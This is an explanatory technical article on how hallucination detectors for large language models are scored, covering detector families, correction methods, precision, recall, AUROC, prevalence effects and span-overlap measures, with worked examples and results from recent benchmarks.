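# Evaluating hallucination detectors by recall, precision and the gains from downstream mitigation

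## Detectors, flags and what follows a flag

A large language model's false sentences usually read as smoothly as its true ones. A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on, such as an invented court case or a revenue figure that appears nowhere in the article the model was summarising. A hallucination detector, which some researchers call a verifier or a monitor, is any method that marks statements as likely hallucinations. Each mark is a flag, and a flag often triggers a remedy, such as deleting the statement, rewriting it or showing the reader a warning.

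Researchers often score the detector alone, but readers care about the text that comes out after mitigation, and a good detection score does not guarantee that this text is good. A detector that catches nearly every hallucination helps little if the rewriting step corrects them badly, and it can do harm if many of its flags fall on correct statements. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), distinguishes detection, which finds a hallucination after it has occurred, from mitigation, which trims or improves the output afterwards, and prevention, which changes the data or the training so that fewer hallucinations arise.

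### False, or missing from the source

Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, use this case to show that a researcher who studies summarisation might call the reply a hallucination while one who studies open-ended question answering might not. An output can also be false but faithful to its source, as when a summary copies a revenue figure that a news article misprinted.

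*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with what is known about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the material given to the model. Faithfulness is the older concern. Liu and colleagues recount that machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) then divided the unfaithful statements in summaries into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the document, as when a summary garbles the article's terms and turns someone into a "former London mayor". Extrinsic hallucinations add something the document never mentions, such as the year 2016 in one of the paper's examples. That year also appeared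 in the reference summary, against which researchers score the models.

An unsupported statement is not always bad. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that content which is correct but absent from the source could improve a summary. Whether a detector should flag such content depends on the application. It probably should when a tool is summarising a patient's notes, but probably not when a general assistant adds a correct date. Anyone counting hallucinations has to decide beforehand what to check statements against, and which source takes precedence when two disagree.

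Researchers also disagree about whether hedged errors count as hallucinations. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only confident errors should count, since a reader who sees "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" at least knows to check. They audited text-based papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that they had done so in their own work. The distinction affects scores, because the detectors that Kim and colleagues re-tested flagged hedged answers more often than confident errors. A benchmark that counts hedged answers as hallucinations can therefore overrate a detector that is poor at catching confident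 errors.

### Three ways to find a hallucination

One family of detectors checks claims against evidence. A program splits the answer into single factual claims and retrieves passages relevant to each, from a supplied document or the web. A second model then judges whether the passages support the claim. The method depends on retrieval, as *MultiHaluDet* (2026) notes, and gaps in the search results weaken the verdicts. It is also slow because one sentence can break into tens of claims, each needing several searches and further model calls.

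A second family of detectors needs no outside evidence. The detector puts the same question to the model several times and compares the answers, on the theory that they will agree if the model has learned the fact and vary if it is hallucinating. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied the idea to general model responses in *SelfCheckGPT*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined it by grouping the answers by meaning before comparing them, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The measure of spread is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If the model is asked for the capital of Canada four times and the answers are Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver and Toronto, the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼ and the entropy is 1.5 bits, whereas it would be zero if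 every answer were Ottawa.

It would also be zero if every sample said Toronto. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) drew ten answers per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a reading-comprehension dataset. About 12% of the hallucinations were identical in all ten answers, so comparing the answers could not have exposed them.

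The third family of detectors uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it writes each token. A small classifier called a probe can be trained to predict from these activations whether the token belongs to a hallucination. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. Their probes run while the model is writing and add almost no computation, but they require thousands of labelled examples for training and access to the model's internals.

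The choice of detector often depends on access to the model, since a company that rents a model through an interface may see only its text. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and grouped them by whether they need text alone, token probabilities, or internal signals. More access raised the best achievable performance but did not guarantee a gain in every setting.

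Most detectors produce a score and flag text when the score crosses a chosen threshold. The flag may cover a whole response, a sentence, a claim, or a span, which is a continuous stretch of characters or tokens.

### What can follow a flag

A flag alone does not change the text; a model or rule called a corrector has to act on it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tests three correctors on the same flagged claims. One claim in the data reads, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the possible 15-year sentence but does not mention the arrest date.

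- Deletion removes the whole claim, and the supported half goes with it.
- Replacement puts in the closest sentence from the source, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison."
- Rewriting gives "She could face 15 years in prison", which drops the date and keeps the rest.

Rewriting works well here, though it also gives a model another chance to make a mistake. Replacement can fail by changing the subject. In another of their examples, a response praised a restaurant's ambiance without support, and the corrector replaced the praise with a source sentence complaining about the menu. The new sentence was supported but didn't mention the ambiance.

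One safeguard is to check the repaired answer too. The pipeline in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) rewrites the claims that the guidelines refute, then splits the new answer into claims and checks each one. It stops when no claim fails, or after three rounds.

A corrector can also retract a claim, telling the reader that it is withdrawn without offering a substitute. Retraction suits cases where the model can detect a probable error but can't correct it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the interpretability company Goodfire, in which a probe's flag prompts the model to choose between correcting, retracting and maintaining the claim. The option to maintain a claim lets the model overrule mistaken flags.

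A harsher remedy is to withhold the answer. Obeso and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer short factual questions, and stopped it and returned "I don't know" whenever a probe's score rose above a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, it got a larger share of its attempted questions right. But any worthwhile cut in hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers, a tradeoff the researchers considered impractical.

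Some systems warn the reader instead of changing the text. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, gave 12 people a model's answers about documents from a fictional company, with a short quiz on each and the documents a click away. Quiz accuracy was 78.1% with no highlighting, 84.4% when suspect sentences were highlighted in a single colour, and 87.5% when contradicted and unverifiable sentences had separate colours. Adding written explanations to the separate colours did not raise accuracy further (86.9%), although participants tended to rank the richer displays as more useful. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers who see some sentences marked may reasonably assume that the rest have been checked. If the detector works by comparing repeated samples, the unmarked text can include errors that the model repeats every time.

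Finally, a detector's output can serve as a training signal, and the flags need not be shown to readers. Prasad and colleagues use probes to grade the model's attempted corrections and retractions, then use the grades as rewards to improve later attempts.

### Counting right and wrong flags

To score a detector, researchers need reference labels, which are judgements by people or a stronger model about which statements are hallucinations. Each statement then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is labelled a hallucination and whether the detector flags it. For example, a detector might read 1,000 statements, 100 of them hallucinations, and flag 180, of which 90 are hallucinations.

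| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real hallucinations that the detector flags (90 out of 100, or 0.90). Precision is the share of flags that mark real hallucinations (90 out of 180, or 0.50). A flag on a sound claim is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that the detector flags (90 out of 900, or 10%).

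The last two are easy to mix up. "Half the flags are wrong" and "the detector wrongly flags one sound claim in ten" describe the same 90 claims, but the first divides them by the number of flags and the second by the number of sound claims. Someone who hears only the 10% figure may greatly underestimate the share of wrong flags the corrector will receive.

The detector that Mulakkayala and colleagues used judged 2,700 whole responses from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported passages by hand. It flagged 740 responses that contained a hallucination and 176 that did not, missed 203 that did, and correctly left 1,581 unflagged. Its recall was therefore 78.5% and its precision 80.8%. The false-alarm rate was 10%, the same as in the invented example, but precision was higher because over a third of these responses contained a hallucination, compared with only a tenth of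 the invented claims. The best probes that Obeso and colleagues trained caught about 70% of hallucinated names, dates and similar details in long texts, also at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

High recall does not guarantee that readers gain much. In the quiz experiment by Kamei and colleagues, the detector used for the highlights flagged all 104 hallucinated sentences out of 605, along with 19 sound ones, so its recall was perfect and its precision about 0.85. The test was easy, because the researchers had planted the hallucinations and the same model, GPT-5, wrote the responses and checked them. Participants with the best display still got one question in eight wrong. Some of those mistakes surely had nothing to do with hallucinations, since 37 of the 100 responses contained none and the participants had a time limit. But even when a flag was correct, a participant could overlook the highlight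 or misread the document.

The same goes for an automatic corrector. If a program deletes all 180 flagged claims in the example above, it removes 90 hallucinations and 90 sound claims, and leaves 10 hallucinations in the text. If it rewrites the flagged claims instead, it may repair most of the hallucinations or only a few, and it may preserve the sound claims or spoil them. Recall, precision and the false-alarm rate are the same in all these cases, so they don't measure how much better the final text will be.

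## Scoring a detector on its own

Recall, precision and the false-alarm rate depend on the score threshold above which a detector flags a statement. Lowering the threshold adds flags and removes none, so recall and the false-alarm rate rise or stay the same. Precision usually falls, because the detector had already flagged the most suspicious statements.

Suppose a detector gives six claims these scores:

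| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Hallucinated | Sound | Hallucinated | Sound | Sound | Sound |

At a threshold of 0.85, the detector flags one of the two hallucinations and nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags both hallucinations and, as a false alarm, one of the four sound claims, so recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 0.67. Precision and recall reported at a single threshold therefore depend as much on the choice of threshold as on the detector.

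A threshold's value also means little outside its own detector. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compares two detectors that look for jumps in a simulated random series, each with a threshold that looks strict. One raised false alarms on 36.1% of the stretches without a jump, and the other on 0.27%.

### What the common scores measure

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) at one threshold:

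F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it equals 0.8 for the six claims at a threshold of 0.5. It gives a missed hallucination the same weight as a false alarm, even when one does more harm than the other. It also leaves out the sound claims that the detector correctly did not flag.

An F1 score is also hard to interpret without knowing how common hallucinations are. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of statements that are hallucinated. If that share is one half, its F1 is 0.67. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from peer reviews of machine-learning papers, using a language model to alter some reviews to make claims the reviewed paper does not support. When GPT-5.2 judged whole reviews, half of them altered, its F1 was 0.68, barely better than flagging every review.

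The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen sound claim, so guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The six claims form eight pairs of one hallucination and one sound claim, and the detector ranks seven correctly, so its AUROC is 0.875.

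This makes AUROC useful for comparing detectors before anyone has settled on a threshold. But it also counts parts of the curve that nobody would use, such as the part where the detector flags most of the sound statements. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ a lot in the part of the curve that people would use.

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate avoids that problem. The researcher sets the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 10% of sound statements, then reports how many hallucinations it catches. Obeso and colleagues report both AUROC and this recall for long answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A detector based on the model's uncertainty about each next token had an AUROC of 0.712, and a version of semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, had one of 0.714. At a 10% false-alarm rate, however, the first caught 30% of the hallucinated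 names, dates and similar details, while semantic entropy caught 39%. Someone still has to choose the false-alarm rate, and 10% may be far too high for the detector's intended use.

Average precision is the mean of the precision values recorded at each hallucination, going down the list from the most suspicious statement. For the six claims the values are 1 and 0.67, so average precision is 0.83. A detector scores higher if it ranks hallucinations at the very top, among the statements that would be flagged first. However, average precision doesn't provide a threshold to use, and its value depends on how common hallucinations are in the test.

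We can see that dependence by replacing each of the four sound claims with ten copies that have the same score. There are now two hallucinations among 42 claims. AUROC is still 0.875. At a threshold of 0.5, recall is still 1 and the false-alarm rate is still 25%, but the detector now flags ten sound claims along with the two hallucinations, so precision drops from 0.67 to 0.17. Average precision drops from 0.83 to 0.58.

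### When hallucinations are rare

If π is the share of statements that are hallucinated and f is the false-alarm rate, precision is

P = Rπ / (Rπ + f(1 − π))

Take the best probe of Obeso and colleagues, with its recall of 72% on long answers at a 10% false-alarm rate. If those two rates stayed fixed while hallucinations became rarer, the formula gives:

| Share hallucinated | Precision | False alarms per correct flag |
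| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 88% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 27% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 7% | 13.8 |

In practice, a detector's error rates also vary, because some sound statements are easier to mistake for errors than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of cases, the detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how closely the harmless cases resembled attacks.

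Hallucination rates vary widely between applications. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) report that annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 responses from people's conversations with 25 models in 2023, and in 60% of the responses about mathematics and numbers. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) report rates from 21% to 57% for four models answering medical questions. A detector may have much higher precision on such data than in a setting where hallucinations are rare.

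Lin and colleagues had two experts check 1,161 real peer reviews from NeurIPS 2024 against the papers under review, without seeing any detector's output. The researchers counted reviewers' own unsupported claims as hallucinations, and the experts found 20, about 1.7%. Several detectors then judged the same reviews. Some had been fine-tuned only on artificially altered reviews from another conference, while the others used only a prompt.

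| Detector | Hallucinations caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Total flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 272 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 280 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 396 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 356 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 20 | 85% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had 100% recall and a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, which meant more than twelve false alarms for every correct flag, or a precision below 8%. Its precision had been 87% on artificial reviews from the same conference, half of which were altered.

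Precision fell mostly because hallucinations are rare in the real reviews. The artificial test implies a false-alarm rate of about 13% and a recall of 85%. If both rates had carried over unchanged to the real reviews, precision would still have been only about 10%. Precision was also low in a separate check, in which the researchers ran their fine-tuned detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and inspected 200 of its flags. Of these, 11 were real hallucinations. Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

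Whether 7% precision is acceptable depends on what follows the flag. Lin and colleagues suggest using the detector as a first screen, which would cut the pile for a human reader from 1,161 reviews to 272. A program that rewrote every flagged review would alter 252 that needed no change. (Choosing a threshold for automatic repair involves the corrector's own error rates, and a later section works through it.)

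The prompted Claude Opus 4.7 missed three hallucinations but raised only three false alarms, a rate of 0.3%. That is the better result for almost any automatic use. It also shows that precision can stay high when hallucinations are rare, if the false-alarm rate is low enough.

Twenty cases are too few to measure recall precisely, however. If a detector's true recall is r, the chance that it catches all 20 is r²⁰. That chance drops to 2.5% when r is 0.83, so the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-32B's 20 out of 20 runs from about 83% to 100%. For Claude's 17 out of 20, it runs from about 62% to 97%. Both detectors judged the same reviews, and they disagreed on three hallucinations, all of which Qwen3-32B caught and Claude missed. If the two had equal recall, three disagreements would all favour the same detector one time in four, so the experiment can't show which has the higher recall. It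 does show a clear difference in false alarms, with counts of 252 and 3 out of 1,141.

### Whole responses and single claims

All those figures treat a review as one item. Researchers often score detectors this way because labeling a whole response takes less work than labeling every claim in it, but the results can mislead for long responses. An answer with five errors counts as caught if the detector finds any of them. A detector that catches each error with a probability of only 30%, independently of the others, will flag such an answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so its response-level recall looks respectable even though it misses most errors.

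False alarms add up in the same way. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, an answer made up of 30 sound claims has a 45% chance of getting at least one flag. The detector's false-alarm rate on such answers would then be 45% when measured per response.

This arithmetic assumes that the detector checks claims separately. A model that reads the whole text at once can behave quite differently. When Lin and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on artificial reviews, it caught 22% of the reviews with hallucinations when judging each review as a whole, and 63% of the hallucinated sentences when judging sentence by sentence. GPT-OSS-120B did better on whole reviews, catching 92% of those with hallucinations and 81% of hallucinated sentences. Neither score can replace the other, and a corrector that has to change particular claims needs a detector that performs well on claims.

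Ren and colleagues scored whole responses, which averaged 134 tokens, or around 100 words. Their best single detector, Qwen-3-32B with a simple prompt, reached an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.48 for flagging every response. Gemma-3-27B had the highest recall, 72%, at a precision of 54%, which implies that it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the responses without hallucinations. Majority votes among several models did no better than the best single model, probably because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

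Obeso and colleagues instead scored each name, date, citation or similar detail in an answer. A detail's score is the highest that the probe gives to any of its tokens. Their strongest probes also fine-tune the model through small sets of added weights, known as LoRA adapters. The same LoRA probe did much better on short trivia answers than on long ones:

| Test, 70-billion-parameter Llama | AUROC | Recall at 10% false alarms |
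| --- | --- | --- |
| Short trivia answers | 0.98 | 95% |
| Long factual answers | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.91 | 71% |

When AUROC drops from 0.98 to 0.90, the share of hallucinations missed rises from 5% to 28%, a much larger change than the drop in AUROC suggests. Short answers are easier to label, but training on them alone isn't enough for detecting hallucinations in long answers. In tests with a smaller Llama model, simple probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, no matter how many trivia examples they were trained on.

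The recall figures cover the details that the annotation marked. Some false statements contain no invented detail. For example, a sentence may credit a real discovery to the wrong real scientist. The annotation sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reliably cover these errors.

Passages that make no factual claim also cause problems. In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot that advises on Indian consumer law. They compared their own system, HalluDetect, with two existing detectors, HHEM 2.1 and LettuceDetect.

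| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHEM 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The existing detectors caught nearly every hallucination, but around 70% of their flags were wrong. They flagged offers of help, questions to the user and common-sense remarks, none of which appear in the retrieved legal documents. HalluDetect uses a language model to list suspect passages, rate each from 1 to 5 for severity, and drop those rated below 4. In one conversation, it kept two unsupported phone numbers, rated 5, and dropped the closing line "Feel free to ask", rated 1. It still made mistakes, such as flagging an email address that the user had supplied earlier in the chat.

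HalluDetect's recall may be somewhat overstated. Annotators worked from its output, marking each flag as right or wrong and adding any missed hallucinations they noticed, so an error that both the system and the annotators overlooked would not lower its recall. The improvement in precision is easier to trust, though even with GPT-4o-mini almost half the flags were wrong.

A single recall figure can also hide large differences between kinds of error. In a check on 50 samples, the automatic detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) caught 98.9% of overt numerical hallucinations but missed 46.6% of a subtler kind, in which the source did not support the size of a figure. Its precision on the subtler kind was 95.1%, so someone who checked only its flags would have had little reason to suspect that it missed so many.

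### Performance on new datasets

A detector can score well by learning something about the test that has little to do with hallucination, such as the type of task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found an example in RAGTruth, the benchmark with hand-marked unsupported passages. RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and writing text from structured data. For one Llama model, 86% of the responses written from structured data contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the others.

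Dubanowska and colleagues examined ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's internal signals to estimate how much an answer draws on the supplied text and how much on the model's own knowledge. Its AUROC over the whole benchmark was 0.73. They then found that a rule that flags all responses written from structured data and no others, without using the responses' text, scored 0.71.

AUROC over a mixed benchmark compares hallucinations in one task with sound responses in another, so recognising the task can raise a detector's score. ReDeEP did far worse within single tasks, with an AUROC of 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data, the last of which is worse than random guessing. Its F1 on structured data was still 0.77, but hallucinations were so common there that flagging every response would have scored about 0.90.

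Dubanowska and colleagues also tested five detectors fitted to RAGTruth, including ReDeEP and simple probes, on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, which is close to guessing. The researchers recommend testing a detector on a different dataset from the one it was fitted to, and comparing it with crude rules like theirs.

Some detectors do transfer to new data. The LoRA probe did as well on medical questions as on general factual ones, although its training included no prompts from the medical dataset. A version of Lin and colleagues' detector trained on altered reviews from the ICLR conference reached an F1 of 0.86 on altered reviews from NeurIPS, compared with 0.90 for a version trained on NeurIPS reviews. But in both cases the new data resembled the training data. The medical answers were also long and factual, and both sets of reviews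 were altered by the same procedure. Dubanowska and colleagues tested transfer between less similar datasets, and they used older Llama models and whole-response labels, so their result does not show that every probe will fail.

Published scores are also hard to compare because researchers test their detectors on different models, prompts and datasets. OpenHalDet, a comparison of 16 detectors by Li and colleagues, holds these conditions fixed. For each model and dataset, every detector evaluates the same responses, and the detectors that compare repeated answers all use the same five extra samples. GPT-4o-mini compares each response with reference answers and labels it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the scoring excludes abstentions. The main measure is AUROC.

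No family of detectors did best everywhere. On each of the four models in the full comparison, the three families, which use text, token probabilities or internal signals, had average scores within five points of one another on a 100-point scale. The best individual detector averaged between 75 and 78 depending on the model, and its results varied widely by task. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, scored 93 on the tool-use dataset and 67 on summaries with the same Llama model. Scores also varied by model, with a probe trained to predict semantic entropy averaging 78 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 62 on a Qwen model of the same size.

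These results allow a fairer comparison between detectors, but a user can't predict precision from them alone, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. They may also overstate how well trained detectors perform. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so a trained detector like SAPLMA was tested on the same task it was trained on.

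## Scoring where the flagged text begins and ends

A corrector that edits single phrases needs the location of the wrong words, so researchers also score the position of each flag. They compare the flagged span with the span marked in the reference labels. The two often differ by a few words or more, and each measure scores that difference differently.

### Measures of overlap

Suppose a text contains one 20-character error. A detector flags 30 characters, consisting of the whole error and 10 characters of correct text beside it.

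Under exact match, a flag is correct only if it begins and ends at the same characters as the label, so a flag that overlaps the label but has different boundaries is incorrect. Under partial overlap, any shared text makes a flag correct, so the same flag would count, but so would a flag on the entire text.

Other measures count characters, or tokens (words and pieces of words). Recall is then the share of the erroneous text that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of the flagged text that is erroneous. F1 combines the two as before. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of characters that are both flagged and erroneous by the number that are flagged, erroneous or both.

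| Measure | Result for the 30-character flag |
| --- | --- |
| Exact match | Miss and false alarm |
| Partial overlap | Hit |
| Character recall | 20/20 = 1 |
| Character precision | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| Character F1 | 0.80 |
| IoU | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| Match at a minimum IoU of 0.75 | Miss and false alarm |

The rule in the last row converts the degree of overlap back into hits and misses. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a dataset of answers that models write after calling a tool, such as a weather service. It pairs each flag with at most one labelled error and counts the pair as a hit if its IoU exceeds 0.75. If a flag is slightly too long, the error therefore counts as missed and the flag as a false alarm. A flag that contains a 20-character error can be at most 26 characters long to pass, which leaves room for about one extra word.

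### Averages over many texts

For a single text, F1 and IoU carry the same information. Let a be the length of the error, b the length of the flag and c the number of characters they share. Precision is c/b and recall is c/a, so

F1 = 2c / (a + b)

IoU = c / (a + b − c)

The first equation gives a + b = 2c/F1. Putting that into the second gives

IoU = c / (2c/F1 − c) = F1 / (2 − F1)

In the example, IoU is 0.80/1.20, or 0.67. IoU rises whenever F1 rises, so the two measures always rank detectors in the same order on a single text. In *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark that combines six hand-labelled datasets, Huang and Lane (2026) cite this relationship as a reason to expect similar rankings from both.

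However, benchmark scores are usually averages over many texts, and the averages can disagree. Suppose two detectors each check two texts, both with a 20-character error, and every flag contains the whole error:

| | Flag lengths | F1 on each text | Mean F1 | IoU on each text | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A | 30 and 30 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Detector B | 20 and 50 | 1.00, 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00, 0.40 | 0.70 |

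Mean F1 and mean IoU can rank two detectors differently. Suppose detector A has an F1 of 0.59 on every text, while detector B is perfect on half the texts and misses everything on the other half. A has the higher mean F1 (0.59 against 0.50), but B has the higher mean IoU (0.50 against 0.42). IoU climbs faster as F1 approaches 1, so its average favours a detector that places some flags perfectly and others badly. The top three detectors on SHAM-Bench are within 0.04 of one another in mean F1, so switching to IoU could change their order.

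Adding up the character counts from all the texts before computing a score would remove the disagreement, since there would be only one set. But long texts would then dominate the result.

### Texts without an error

If a text has no error and the detector flags nothing, F1 and IoU are both 0/0, so the evaluator has to choose a value. Huang and Lane evidently score this case as 1 and any flag on a clean text as 0, because otherwise the averages they report for clean texts would be impossible. A small Qwen model averaged 0.13 on these texts when it answered directly and 0.67 when it reasoned first.

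This convention rewards detectors that flag nothing. Of the 2,700 test responses in RAGTruth, 1,757 are clean, so a detector that never flagged anything would average 0.65 across the test set. SHAM-Bench includes nearly all 2,700 responses. On that part of the benchmark, GPT-5-mini, prompted to list unsupported passages, averages about 0.56, which is lower than a detector that flags nothing would score.

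Olmo 3 7B Think, a small open model in the benchmark, may have benefited in this way. When Huang and Lane used an automatic method to improve its prompt, its F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.79 on RAGTruth's question answering but fell from 0.50 to 0.36 on text written from structured data, where hallucinations are much more common. After the change, its precision equaled its recall on each task. A model that flags almost nothing would be expected to produce this pattern, because an empty prediction scores 1 on both measures for a clean text and 0 on both for any other.

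Ivanov and colleagues leave clean texts out of their span scores. They also leave out texts where the detector misidentifies the type of error. Silence earns nothing under this convention, but flags on the 5,252 clean answers in the test set cost nothing either, and nor do errors that the detector fails to recognise. The span score therefore measures only how well a detector places its flags once it has recognised an error, and it needs a response-level score beside it:

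| Detector | Response-level F1 | Span F1 at IoU 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned on ToolHACE | 95.4 | 79.0 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned on ToolHACE | 93.6 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted without examples | 65.0 | 65.8 |

The two fine-tuned models are almost equally good at recognising faulty answers, but Qwen places its flags much more accurately.

None of these measures can score omissions, because missing text has no span to mark. In 1,321 of the ToolHACE test answers, the model left out something the user needed.

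### How far people agree on boundaries

Span scoring treats the labelled boundaries as correct, although people often disagree about where they belong. In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in 14 languages, systems marked hallucinated text in models' answers. The main labels covered text marked by more than half of the annotators, and the organisers scored systems by their character-level IoU with those labels. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry with the best average rank among 43 groups.

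The team also labelled the English validation set by hand. Their annotators' IoU with the official labels averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.48, while their best system reached 0.57. Huang and colleagues describe this as better-than-human accuracy, but the comparison measures agreement with the official annotators. The team notes that its members did not have the same reference material as those annotators and may have followed different guidelines. They also found that people who agreed about which facts were wrong still marked different words.

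One of the team's weaker systems checked the answer's facts against a knowledge graph, a structured list of entities and their relations, and then asked a model to find the words that expressed each false fact. Its IoU on the English test set was 0.22, compared with 0.56 for a simple prompt that used the same retrieved evidence. The researchers' manual inspection suggested that the knowledge-graph system identified false facts reasonably well but often marked the wrong words for them, so IoU can be low even when detection is fairly good.

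Agreement is higher when everyone works from the same instructions. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduced PsiloQA, a dataset in which GPT-4o marked the errors in other models' answers to questions based on Wikipedia. Three people then marked 100 of the English answers, using the general instructions written for GPT-4o. The average IoU between pairs of people was 0.77, and the three people's combined markings matched GPT-4o's with an IoU of 0.71. The best detector that Rykov and colleagues fine-tuned on this data also scored 0.71 on the English test answers. Further gains on that test might come more from learning where GPT-4o tends to draw boundaries than from better detection.

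Short errors are the hardest to score fairly. If one person marks "March 26" and another marks "on March 26", the two spans share 8 of 11 characters, an IoU of 0.73. They would fail the 0.75 rule even though the two people agree completely about the mistake. The rule is easier to defend for ToolHACE, where most errors are artificial edits and the edit sets the boundary. For Mu-SHROOM, Huang and colleagues suggest comparing a system with whichever single annotator it matches best. This is more forgiving, but it lets a system match a different annotator on each text.

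### Current results on SHAM-Bench

SHAM-Bench, from October 2026, contains 6,461 texts from six tasks. The table gives the mean token-level F1 for each detector that marks spans. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, reasoned before answering.

| Detector | Six-task mean | Answers from a source | Structured data | Open questions | Biographies | Summaries | Translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
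| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| FAVA | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on PsiloQA | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

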